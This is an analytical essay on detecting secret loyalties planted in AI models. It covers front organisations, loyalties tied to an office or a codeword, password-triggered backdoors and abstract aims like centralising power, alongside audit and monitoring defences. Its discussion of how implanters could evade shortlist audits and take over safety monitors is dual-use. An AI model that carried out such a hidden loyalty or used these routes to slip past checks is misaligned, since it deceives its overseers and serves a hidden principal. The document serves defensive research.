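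The people who run a front can also turn against its owner. Earle, Gehlbach and colleagues, in *Oligarch Networks*, argue that when oligarchs hide their holdings, more distant and diffuse ownership is harder for outsiders to see through but raises the risk of betrayal. The same should be partly true of a proxy principal. A new director could align Lowfield with the opposition, and a model loyal to the institute would follow. The parallel is imperfect because a frontman who holds shares can keep them, while a director who doesn't know about the model can't deliberately exploit it. But the director could still redirect the model unknowingly by changing the institute's goals.

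If the trade-off holds here, an implanter will prefer fronts run by relatives and close allies, which are also the easiest for an auditor to find.

Using a front may also require telling the model about it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argued that planting a loyalty takes training content that identifies the principal and presents its interests favourably, and that defenders can look for this content. The commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a model already has information about who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, and has as much about far more obscure organisations. In the commenter's view, the model's actions would become less predictable without further information only if the organisation were fictional, such as an invented union of pipefitters in Birmingham.

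Kwon accepted the point about knowledge but maintained the main claim that the hard part is getting a model to pursue someone's interests as a goal across many situations. The commenter expected this to take fairly little data for any moderately well-known affiliation. Neither had run the experiment, so the amount of data needed is still unknown.

If Lowfield, the minister's front institute, is well known, the model will already have learned about it from public sources, but an auditor who maps the minister's connections can find it in those sources too. If Lowfield is new or nearly invisible, the auditor will probably miss it, but the implanter has to describe it to the model, which leaves material in the training data.

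An auditor with access to the data could look for small organisations that appear in it far more often than their size would explain. Without the data, the auditor could ask the model detailed questions about Lowfield and similar institutes. Models absorb so much trivia that detailed knowledge of an obscure body is not suspicious by itself, but knowledge beyond the public record would be. This check can work even when the loyalty is inactive.

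Counting mentions could fail against a more sophisticated attack. Kwon's post describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which models came to favour the United Kingdom after training on data from which the researchers had removed every overt reference to it. The effect survived even when the automated checker had an exact description of the attack. But favouring a country is very different from planning on somebody's behalf, and every language model already has information about the United Kingdom. It is hard to see how a model could become loyal to an institute missing from its earlier training data without some text that describes it.

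### Testing affiliates and similar organisations

The auditor's first response is to map each candidate's affiliations before testing begins. The map should include organisations that the candidate owns, funds or staffs, those run by relatives and former aides, and those that would gain from the same decisions. Company registers, charity filings and investigative journalism will supply many of the names. A second model that the auditor has no reason to distrust could suggest more.

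Averaging the results for all of a candidate's affiliates can hide a loyalty to one of them. If the model favours Lowfield by 30 points and treats the minister's other 39 affiliates normally, the group average rises by less than one point. A better test makes the affiliates compete. The auditor could ask the model to choose which of 40 institutes should receive a grant, and repeat the question 20 times with the order shuffled and the details of the applications varied. A model that chose at random would pick a given institute about once in every two sets of 20, and the chance that it would pick that institute five or more times in one set is about one in 9,000. Even a model with no secret loyalty will pick famous institutes more often, so the auditor has to group institutes of similar standing. Covering all 1,000 affiliates would take 25 sets, or 500 conversations. The method only detects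 a loyalty that affects choices of this sort, and a cautious model might avoid favouritism that is so easy to count.

The second reply is to test categories as well as names. The auditor asks whether the model favours think tanks that want a stronger interior ministry over those that don't, as well as whether it favours Lowfield. The category test could work even if the auditor doesn't know the front's name, if a planted loyalty tends to spread to similar actors.

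One piece of evidence that it can comes from the less precise variant that Lamerton and Roger made alongside their three main models. The variant did not show the planted behaviour in 81% of conversations about other politicians, a measure called principal selectivity, compared with 99% to 100% for the main models. The exceptions were concentrated among politicians who resembled the principal. The variant showed the behaviour in nine of 17 conversations (53%) about one of them, but in none of 11 about a politician less like the principal.

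The politician with the highest rate was about 41 percentage points above the average for the other seven. An auditor who had never thought of the true principal could have used this gap to identify the right part of politics, though it would have pointed to the wrong person. The auditor would also have needed to know the activation condition, because all of these conversations included it.

There were only between four and 23 conversations for each politician, and some of the spread is probably scoring error. The researchers checked a sample by hand, found that the automated judge had over-counted, and put the true total nearer 13 in 100 than 19. The model also showed the behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations in which the user's extreme views were directed against the principal. Lamerton and Roger read the pattern across politicians as loyalty to a category. The 39% result suggests that the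 model had also become less careful with extremists whenever the principal came up, which isn't quite the same as loyalty to anyone.

A more careful implanter can largely avoid the spread, as the three main models show, so a category test is best at catching careless work. The loyalty also spread by resemblance, from one politician to others like them. The minister and Lowfield are connected by control and don't resemble each other much. If a loyalty to Lowfield spread in the same way, it would reach other think tanks with similar views well before it reached the minister. Auditors who use category tests to look for fronts should therefore build the categories around the kinds of organisation a candidate might hide behind, not around people who resemble the candidate.

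## Loyalty to whoever holds a credential or an office

An auditor who discovers a front organisation can add its name to the list. An implanter can avoid naming anyone by making the model serve whoever holds a certain office or presents a certain codeword.

Suppose the engineer who works for the interior minister doesn't use the Lowfield Institute. The engineer could make the model loyal to the minister by name, to the office of interior minister, or to anyone who presents a codeword, which the engineer then gives to the minister. The minister benefits in all three cases at first, but who benefits after the minister loses the job may depend on which option the engineer chose.

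| The model is loyal to | Minister, in office | Minister, after dismissal | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister by name | Favours | Favours | Ordinary treatment |
| The office | Favours | Ordinary treatment | Favours |
| Whoever has the codeword | Favours, if the minister presents it | Favours, if the minister presents it | Favours, if the successor presents it |

A shortlist audit that includes the minister can catch loyalty to the minister personally. It can often catch loyalty to the office too, although the auditor may wrongly conclude that the loyalty is personal. To tell the two apart, the auditor can give the model documents in which someone else has taken over the ministry and check whether it favours the successor instead. Adding offices to the list takes little extra work, since the list doubles if every candidate holds one office.

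A model loyal to the codeword has a bearer principal, meaning that it serves whoever has the codeword. The audit depends on the loyalty being attached to an identity the auditor can name, but the model need not contain any name. Even if the codeword were in every test conversation, the audit would miss the loyalty, because the score would rise equally for the candidate and the matched controls, leaving the difference between them at zero.

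The auditor would have to compare conversations with and without the codeword, which means searching for an unknown input. The list was supposed to make that search unnecessary. There are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, so an auditor who tried a million a day would need about 570 years to try them all.

This may not count as a secret loyalty under the definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which requires a specific actor. The engineer had one in mind, but the model favors whoever holds the credential or office.

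### Why a loyal model might check who is asking

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives two reasons why a loyal model may need to identify its principal. First, the model starts out unsure of the principal's interests, and those interests can change, so it probably needs to hear from the principal occasionally. Second, if it treats the principal's instructions differently from other people's, it has to be able to tell them apart.

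Some loyalties don't need authentication. The models that Lamerton and Roger built responded to the user's political views and never had to recognise the politician whom the models favoured. A model could likewise learn a minister's wishes from speeches and news reports and act on them. Authentication is necessary when the principal wants to give private instructions, or wants things that no minister would ask for in public.

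The post names three means of authentication: a password, a test of knowledge that the model believes only the principal has, and recognition of the principal from their writing style or from features of the context that are hard to fake. An auditor can exploit weaknesses in the last two. A model can check a private fact only if the fact is in its training data or in something it can read. Recognising a style requires samples of the principal's writing, which an auditor can also collect and imitate if the principal is a public figure. For an obscure principal, the implanter probably has to add the samples to the training data, where an auditor can find them.

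For a model loyal to the minister by name, a password is evidence that the minister is present, and other evidence could outweigh it, such as a message that gets the minister's own plans wrong. Such evidence is irrelevant for a model with a bearer principal, because whoever has the password is the principal.

### Passwords that activate a goal and passwords that remove safeguards

In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson writes that a hidden password could make a model pursue a hidden goal, such as advancing a particular person's interests. The password could instead remove the model's safeguards, so that the model carries out whatever instructions follow.

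A password that removes safeguards always creates a bearer principal, because the model then serves whoever holds the password. A password that activates a hidden goal may not, because the goal can name its beneficiary. If the goal is to serve a particular minister, a thief who entered the password would start a model that works for the minister. The password is then an activation condition, and an audit that doesn't use it can miss the loyalty even if the minister is on its list of likely beneficiaries. If the hidden goal is instead to help whoever entered the password, the password both activates the loyalty and determines who benefits.

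Davidson calls password-activated loyalties "very hard for audits to catch" when a company audits the finished model but has not kept a tamper-proof record of its training data. The note does not explain why, but presumably the main reason is that an audit samples conversations and none of them will contain the password. Lamerton and Roger's fixed techniques found nothing without the politician's name, even though the activation condition in their study was far easier to guess than a password.

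Davidson is a lot less worried about the password that removes safeguards, since its holder still has to direct the attack, but suspects that the password may be much harder to defend against. An auditor has less to find, because the model has no hidden goal or beneficiary, and any capable model can already carry out harmful instructions once its safeguards are gone.

### Dismissed ministers and stolen codewords

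If the minister loses office, a model loyal to the office starts helping the successor, who may be a political enemy. This loyalty would also be least reliable when an official planning to stay in power illegally needed it most. If two people claim the office after a disputed election, the model has to choose between them. It might go by court rulings, news reports or its operator's instructions. If its information is out of date, it might keep favouring someone who left office months ago.

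An auditor can use the disputed succession as a test. A model with no planted loyalty should treat the two claimants much as it treats rival claimants in a comparable country. If the model consistently favours the sitting official, that would suggest its loyalty is to that person or to whoever controls the ministry.

If an aide copies the minister's codeword, a model with a bearer principal will serve the aide as readily as the minister, and the minister can't cancel the codeword unless somebody modifies the model again. Different copies of the model could end up working against each other, some for the minister and others for the aide. Nobody, including the implanter, knows what a single copy would do if both gave it instructions in the same conversation.

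An auditor who stole the codeword could demonstrate the planted behaviour at will, but this would not show who was meant to benefit. Only records of who has used the codeword, or who had access to the model during training, can connect the behaviour to the minister.

### What the holder gives up

A codeword can be stolen, and if its holder loses it, nobody can use the loyalty. The holder also has to get the codeword to a running copy of the model. However widely institutions use the model, it helps the minister only in conversations that include the codeword. If a stranger without the codeword asks for a summary of a report that criticises the minister, the model won't soften the criticism. Each use of the codeword can also leave a record with the company that runs the model.

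Some evidence on how reliably credentials work comes from developers who have planted them for protection. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, tested three such schemes on versions of Llama 2, an openly available language model with about 7 billion parameters. One scheme, a hidden fingerprint, makes the model give a fixed response to a secret phrase so that its owner can prove where it came from. The fingerprint survived all the later training that Li and Kim tried, but it was easy to set off by accident. When they put a random wrong phrase in a format like the original, the model gave the planted response more than half the time. It also gave the response in 0.7% of runs with no prompt. At that rate, an auditor who sampled about 430 outputs would have a 95% chance of seeing it. The owner could verify ownership only once, because the check exposed the secret.

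In another scheme, a key unlocked medical knowledge that the model otherwise withheld. This behaviour was less durable. The model's accuracy at telling authorised from unauthorised questions fell from 93% to 72% after further training on one common dataset, and to 86% after training on another. It was also less secure. Without the key, direct questions produced restricted answers in 0.3% of attempts, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) produced them in 46%.

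Li and Kim attribute the difference to how much behaviour the trigger has to control. A single memorised response interferes little with the rest of the model, while a broad class of behaviour overlaps with ordinary answers, so later training is more likely to disturb it. A loyalty that covers many tasks resembles the medical key more than the fingerprint. If the pattern holds, a bearer loyalty may fade as the developer updates the model, and an auditor may sometimes trigger the behaviour without the credential. But the evidence comes from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and from schemes that did not have to withstand a determined audit.

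Loyalty to an office avoids most of these problems. There is no secret that could leak, and the holder need not contact the model, because the model can use public sources to identify the holder and infer roughly what they want. The model can therefore act for the holder unprompted in any conversation that affects the office. The logs would contain the biased answers but no credential. An office also has much greater activation breadth than a codeword. However, a shortlist audit could detect the loyalty, and the minister could lose the model to a successor. Any private instructions from the minister would also still need authentication.

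### Impersonating the principal

The spring 2026 post points out that defenders can exploit authentication by falsely convincing the model that it is in contact with its principal, then watching what it does. The post suggests creating this false belief by training the model on invented documents, editing its written reasoning, or changing its beliefs directly.

An auditor could test for loyalty to a particular minister, or to the minister's office, by writing a realistic exchange in which the minister's private staff ask for help with something improper, such as delaying the release of an unfavourable court ruling, and then running the same exchange with staff from other ministries. A model used in government has good reasons to follow a minister's lawful instructions, so favouring the minister is evidence of loyalty only when those reasons don't apply.

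If a model is loyal to whoever holds a credential, an auditor can't trigger the loyalty by convincing it that the user is a particular person, such as a minister. The auditor has to make the model act as if it had just seen the credential. Editing its reasoning to say that the user has authenticated might work if the loyalty depends on that reasoning, but not if the credential triggers the behaviour directly. A researcher could test this by training a model organism to be loyal to anyone who gives a password, then editing its reasoning to say that the user has given it.

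The *AuditBench* model that flattered Anthropic researchers revealed the credential it responded to, a claim to work at Anthropic, when a tool had it write the user's messages. A random codeword is much less likely to appear in messages generated this way.

An auditor might also try to recover the credential from the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in some classifiers that no efficient test can detect without the key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since shown that an attacker who only poisons training data cannot get this protection.

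Kaneko argues that an attacker can plant a condition through labelled examples only if the training process can learn it from them. A defender who has the model's weights, knows the training procedure and holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same process and learn the same condition. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no configuration in which the attack worked and the defender could not reconstruct the condition.

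Auditors may struggle to get the examples that reconstruction needs, because someone has to have caught the credential in use. If the credential is a single codeword, one catch already reveals it. Reconstruction is more useful against a looser condition, such as a writing style, where the holder can keep producing new triggering messages and blocking the known ones does little. Reconstruction also requires knowing that a backdoor exists, which is usually what an audit is meant to establish.

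### Monitoring the model in use

Since the holder has to contact the model, a defender can wait for that contact. If the minister used the codeword 20 times a week for a year, a monitor that recognised only one use in 1,000 would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the 1,040 uses, if its chances were independent. They may well not be, because a monitor that misses the codeword once will probably miss it every time. The monitor should therefore also check for what follows the codeword, such as a sudden change in how readily the model helps.

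Banerjee argues that defenders could concentrate on what people write to AI systems, since human messages should remain easier to monitor than the output of very capable models. That argument is about catching a person who orders an AI researcher to plant a loyalty, and who has to explain what they want in order to do so. But a codeword could look like ordinary text and give no sign of what the person wants. The monitor also has to cover everything the model reads, because a codeword need not arrive in a chat message. Davidson's examples include an insider who puts it into a code base or into the standing instructions that a company gives its model.

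Davidson lists some possible methods as open research questions, including searching for unusual internal activity and comparing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it on data without the password. The comparison could work because the smaller model would learn the original's ordinary behaviour but not its behaviour with the password, so a large disagreement between the two on some input would be suspicious.

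A monitor built from the same model may share the flaw. Forethought's note warns that a password which removes safeguards could also take over the models meant to report the attack. A monitor from another company would be safer. Banerjee expects secret loyalties to be uncorrelated across companies, because one principal is unlikely to get into all of them. This protection weakens if one company pulls so far ahead that no comparable model can check its own. Neither kind of monitor helps if the holder runs a private copy of an openly released model, because nobody else sees the logs, though that copy can help the holder only with what the holder gives it.

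### Letting the defender modify the model last

Davidson also asks whether a defender could remove an unknown password after the implanter has finished. The defender would plant several passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also learned to ignore the implanter's. This was only a proposal when the note appeared in January 2026, but two groups have since tested versions of it on simple backdoors.

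Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, worked with models that refused harmful requests unless a hidden trigger was present. They added their own trigger with the same effect, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing it. The table shows the share of harmful requests containing the original, unknown trigger that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to refuse.

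| Form of the unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary training on refusals | Planting and removing a known trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Writing style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The effect carried over to triggers quite unlike the defender's own, which was a made-up word, but not reliably to different behaviour. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a trigger for insults, backdoors that unlocked harmful answers often survived. So the defender has to know roughly what the hidden trigger does.

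This method may suit the threat that Davidson thought might be harder to defend against, a password that removes safeguards. Its effect is known, and Iwahana and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. Davidson's other category, a password that activates a hidden goal, could lead to almost any behaviour, so the defender would have to guess which to practise on.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a similar but less consistent effect. They took six models of up to 8 billion parameters with eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals, and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing a backdoor that made the model call itself Bob left the French one nearly intact. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence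 mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Every trigger was three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), researchers found substitute triggers for backdoored image classifiers and trained the classifiers to ignore them. On one standard set of images, attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three types of backdoor. Language models may behave differently, but a defender who has trained out some triggers should not assume that the behaviour behind them is gone.

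Davidson also suggests a master password that overrides all the others, which the defender would include in every conversation. Li and Kim tested a similar defense, a secret phrase that a provider adds to keep a model safe. When users trained a competing trigger into the model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 18.8% with both the phrase and the trigger present. The protective phrase still worked most of the time, but an attacker with a bearer loyalty may need to succeed only once.

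None of these experiments involved a loyalty, and Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who expected it. The method is still worth trying on a suspect model because the defender needs neither the credential nor a beneficiary's name and, at least in the Llama tests, it did not reduce the model's general usefulness.

### Auditors who work for the office

An auditor can add an office to the list of likely beneficiaries, but may have no incentive to do so. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), raises this problem. The executive branch has a strong incentive to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign state, but no such incentive to look for models that favour its own officials. Yet FAI argues that the only public bodies able to evaluate advanced models belong to the executive.

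The same officials can influence the companies. FAI points to chip export licences, antitrust enforcement, and the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each. An official might not have to ask for favourable treatment, because firms that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. FAI also calls evaluation dual-use, because the access that lets a government check a model for hidden loyalties also lets it influence how the model behaves.

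FAI proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar independence. In a newsletter version of the piece, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress. Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models that many officials already use.

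Companies have the same conflict of interest. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that senior executives can often override security controls, give business reasons for unusual access and influence internal reviews. An internal audit team that reports to the chief executive is poorly placed to test for loyalty to the chief executive, even though an outsider would test that name first.

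If the audit moved to Congress, the list would probably omit congressional leaders instead, and they could be principals too. It would be better to have several auditors who answer to rival institutions and add names and offices to a common list. The president's staff would be keen to test for loyalty to the Speaker of the House, and the Speaker's staff for loyalty to the president. Neither would think to list someone who holds a codeword, so the rivals should also agree on who keeps the usage logs and who may search them.

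## Abstract aims such as centralising control

An office or a codeword can still be traced to whoever holds it. An implanter can avoid this by planting an abstract aim, a goal that mentions no actor. The engineer who works for the interior minister might give the model a preference for moving decisions from courts, local councils and parliament to central government. The minister, who runs the national police, would gain from many such moves, but the goal does not mention the minister, the ministry or the Lowfield Institute.

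A shortlist audit assumes that a model's secret loyalty is to an actor, so it can miss a loyalty to an abstract aim. Suppose an ordinary model supports proposals to centralise police powers half the time, and the altered model supports them 80% of the time, whoever makes them. The auditor tests an interior minister on the shortlist and finds that the model supports the minister's proposals 80% of the time. The matched controls are interior ministers of comparable countries with similar proposals, and the model supports theirs 80% of the time too. Because there is no difference, the audit finds no loyalty to the minister. A badly chosen set of controls might catch the model by accident. For example, mayors usually want to decentralise police powers, so comparing the minister with a group of mayors would show a large gap.

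Looking inside the model for signs of a principal fails for the same reason. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes searching for internal representations that give one actor's interests a special status, but this model has none. An abstract aim therefore leaves defenders without a specific principal to look for, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a foothold.

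### Serving a person or sharing a goal

A model could want what the minister wants in two ways, which match the two AIs in the animal welfare example from *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* A model that serves the minister's interests because they are the minister's is aligned with the minister *de dicto*, which the post requires for a secret loyalty. A model that wants centralised policing for its own sake is aligned *de re*.

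*De dicto* and *de re* models behave differently when the person's interests change. If the minister leaves the government to lead a regional party that wants local control of the police, a *de dicto* model starts to promote local control, while a *de re* model continues to promote centralisation. An auditor can test for this difference with staged documents, as with loyalty to an office.

Many possible aims are harder to classify. The table sorts some of them by how many actors fit the description.

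| Planted aim | Who fits it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen this country's executive | One institution, whoever runs it | Loyalty to an office |
| Strengthen the executive in any country | Every government | Abstract aim |
| Favour this company's largest shareholder | One person at a time | Loyalty to a position that can change hands |
| Favour the largest shareholder of any company | Thousands of people | Abstract aim |
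| Concentrate control in few hands | Nobody in advance | Abstract aim |
| Promote an ideology | Anyone who shares it | Abstract aim, unless one party or leader defines it |

A description that only one actor can ever fit picks out that actor as a name would. Suppose a model favours the politician who introduced a certain police law. If the model knows who that politician is, a test that uses the politician's name will work as usual. If it doesn't, the auditor can bring out the favouritism by mentioning the law in the test.

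The largest shareholder of a particular company is also one person, but that person can sell the shares. As with an office, the auditor can separate the person from the position, in this case by testing both the candidate and a stranger with and without the shares. A model whose aim is to see control concentrated will respond to the name or the shares only when the decision itself would concentrate control.

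Ideologies are often attached to organisations. Banerjee and Aarne's example of ideological bias is sentiment in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, which is an actor as well as a body of ideas, so an auditor can put it on the list of likely beneficiaries. But if a model favoured one-party rule everywhere, comparing the party with other ruling parties would show nothing unusual.

### What the implanter gives up

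A model whose aim is to centralise control will help anyone who is centralising it. Suppose an interior minister pays for such a model, and the prime minister later decides to abolish the ministry and run the police directly. The model has reason to help the prime minister against the interior minister. For the same reason, it may help foreign governments that the minister regards as enemies.

As the spring 2026 post points out, a loyal AI has the advantage of its principal's money, authority and contacts, but it also has to keep the principal alive and avoid actions the principal would condemn. A model with an abstract aim lacks that advantage and doesn't know that it has a sponsor. It might treat the minister as just another official who could help or obstruct it.

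The same post argues that planting a loyalty works better than planting one's own values, because people can't fully work out what they value by introspection. A loyal model can learn what the person values over time, while a model with fixed values has only those the implanter managed to give it. That limitation is a serious problem for someone who means to hand long-term control to AI systems, but it matters less to a minister who wants one easily described thing for the next five years.

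According to the post, it is also unlikely that anyone will plant an ideology, because few people are both committed to a deeply unpopular ideology and able to subvert a model's development, whereas most lab employees are self-interested. That seems right about extremists, but it leaves out popular views. Many people with access to training might believe that government should be stronger, or that regulators should leave technology companies alone, and some might see little harm in tilting a model toward such views.

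The minister cannot redirect an abstract aim by giving the model instructions, so if the minister changes sides, someone has to retrain the model. But the lack of contact also helps the minister, because there is no codeword to steal, no suspicious message in the logs and no principal for a defender to impersonate.

### Aims that spread further than intended

The model may also learn a different aim from the one the implanter tried to plant. The best-known evidence for this is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Researchers first reported the effect in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the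 time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

Ordinary safety testing would probably catch a model like that. But Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so their result is weak evidence about what happens when someone deliberately plants a goal.

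Experiments with political slants come closer to testing abstract aims. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, gave versions of GPT-4.1 a right-leaning or left-leaning slant on economics. The slant spread to the models' answers on criminal justice, the environment and holiday planning, while their accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. When asked open questions about social groups, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 0% for the original.

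Graham and colleagues scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1, on a wider set of prompts, many of which pushed towards extreme content. The right-leaning model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts about hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts about hard-left ones. The model had apparently learned, in part, to go along with extremism of any kind, which is of no use to someone with a political programme.

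Even the direction of the spread can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained "coastal" and "southern" versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer different sports teams. They expected one to become more liberal and the other more conservative. On nine questions chosen in advance, the two versions mostly answered alike and showed no clear political lean, though both occasionally gave radical answers.

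These effects may also be less stable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the earlier training answers. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly move the models into misalignment and back. An implanter who tested an aim in one setting could therefore misjudge how well it would hold up in another.

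Banerjee raises the same worry about loyalties. Someone trying to make a model favour Kim Jong Un's position on the Korean peninsula might end up with one that supported authoritarian governments in general, and people would notice. But Banerjee sees little evidence so far that this will be a bottleneck, because the planted favouritism stayed on its intended target in two experiments. In one, by Draganov and colleagues, the models favoured the United Kingdom. In the other, by Lamerton and Roger, the three main models kept almost entirely to one politician. When that politician came up but the activation condition was absent, the models showed the planted behaviour in at most 2.5% of conversations.

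Both experiments had a target with a clear boundary. An implanter can check whether favour towards one politician has spread to another, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's less precise variant. The boundary of centralising control is much harder to define. It might include a hospital merging two departments, a parent taking over the household budget, or the model's own developer buying a competitor. The implanter would have to decide which of these to include and then check that the model's behaviour matched. Neither experiment planted an abstract aim, so Banerjee's reply is more convincing for loyalties than for such aims.

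### Implanters who gain from any centralisation

The case against abstract aims is weakest when the implanter already holds central power. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to stage AI-enabled coups. Centralising control will often give these people more power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance.

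A model that strengthens the executive is nearly as useful to a president as one loyal to the president, as long as the president stays in office. Similarly, a model that favours letting the strongest AI developer grow appeals to the head of a company far ahead of its competitors, because there are few rivals to capture much of the gain. These implanters also have less need to send instructions, because the aim matches their interests for as long as they keep their position.

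Even people who would gain from centralised control may eventually need AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Forethought imagines a US government project in 2030 that brings advanced AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves, who makes every later system personally loyal and eventually sends combat robots to surround the White House. If the systems had instead been given the aim of centralising control, they would have helped while the project was gaining power. But they would have had no reason to side with Reeves against the president, who was also at the centre of power and had the better legal claim to command them.

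An abstract aim can therefore help concentrate power without determining who gets it. This suits an incumbent who expects no serious challenger. Few people fit that description, and they are already near the top of any list of likely beneficiaries. The model will still pass an audit based on such a list, but if another test reveals the aim, investigators will have a good idea whose access to check first.

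### Measuring which way power moves

An abstract aim affects how the model treats everyone, so an auditor can look for it without naming a beneficiary. One way is to write mirrored pairs of requests. In one version, a ministry asks for help taking over a power that local councils hold. In the other, the councils ask for help taking over the same power from the ministry. The auditor then counts how often the model gives better help to the centralising side.

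If an unslanted model would favour the centralising side in half of the pairs, 400 independent pairs would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A model that favoured centralisation 60% of the time would be four standard errors from the expected result, which would almost never happen by chance. This test takes 800 conversations, fewer than the 2,500 needed to test 25 names with four matched controls each. Subtler slants take more pairs to detect, and the auditor would need about 4,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a model that favoured centralisation 52% of the time.

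The auditor can also measure who gains without guessing the model's aim in advance. The model might make several hundred decisions about contracts, appointments and draft rules, and the auditor would then tally which actors benefited. Sorting those actors by size, age or closeness to government could reveal an aim that nobody had thought of. If the auditor tries 20 ways of sorting them, on average one will pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, so the auditor should test any finding again on new decisions.

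*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), an early test of this general kind, measured how often 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, refused to help users shift power. On average, the models refused 3% of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, 15% of those in which someone else lost power and the user gained none, and 24% of those in which the user took power from someone else. Refusal rates followed this order in all 24 models. They also rose with the number of people who would lose out, from 14% for attempts to take power from an individual to 41% for attempts to take it from a whole society.

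This gives auditors a normal pattern to compare a suspect model with. A model loyal to the aim of centralising control should be unusually unlikely to refuse requests for help with power grabs at a society's expense. It might also be more willing to help users who already have power. Martorell and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction. Across the three kinds of request combined, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step from a newcomer to an established user to a dominant one.

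However, the test would miss some planted aims. It counts refusals, so a model that helped everyone but gave dominant users better advice would look normal. The requests involved no harmful or illegal means, and each model answered each request only once, with its reasoning switched off. The most permissive model refused 1% of the power-shifting requests, or about six out of 576, too few to show any pattern. For models like that, an auditor would have to score the quality of the help.

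Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because it shows up consistently and evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. They think the main obstacle is that the US government lacks the staff and procedures to do this. But they warn that detection becomes much harder if a model can scheme, and that developers may struggle to remove a bias even after finding it.

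Their most important reservation is that people disagree about what counts as neutral. The calculation above assumes that a fair model would favour centralisation half the time, but good advice might favour it far more often in a country where local police forces are corrupt. If a government body sets the standard, its assessment may also become political, and the officials who would gain from centralisation might decide how much of it is normal.

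### Comparing models from different companies

An auditor can give the same decisions to models from several companies and look for one that stands apart. The other models supply a baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of neutrality. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison of 17 models from eight providers, using material from real influence campaigns by authoritarian states. In all but one of the Chinese-developed models, compliance was 55 to 78 percentage points lower for factually grounded claims critical of China than for matched harmless claims. The exception was Z.ai's GLM 5.2. China would be on any auditor's list of likely beneficiaries, but the same comparison could also expose a slant that favoured nobody in particular.

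For loyalties, such comparisons rely on Banerjee's point that one principal is unlikely to compromise every company. Banerjee allows exceptions if one company pulls far ahead or if a single actor does compromise them all.

This reasoning is weaker for abstract aims, because different actors can implant the same aim without coordinating. The heads of three AI companies would each want a model loyal to themselves, but they might all be content with models that favoured large developers over regulators.

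A single actor could also reach several companies more easily with an abstract aim. Banerjee and Aarne note that attackers can poison public training data without access to any company, though they can't control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect. Companies draw on much of the same public text, so one campaign might affect several models. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether this method could produce a sophisticated loyalty, but a broad slant needs less precision.

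Models from different companies already share some slants that nobody is known to have planted. Martorell and colleagues expected geopolitical bias to depend on the developer's country, but US and Chinese models leaned the same way. Both were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help US users take power from others. The effects were small, but they show a limit of comparing models across companies. The comparison reveals how far one model departs from the rest, so it will miss any slant they all share.

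Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will eventually pull ahead of the others. In the Reeves scenario, outside organisations can't detect the planted loyalties because the project has outgrown all its competitors. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but that requires several good providers.

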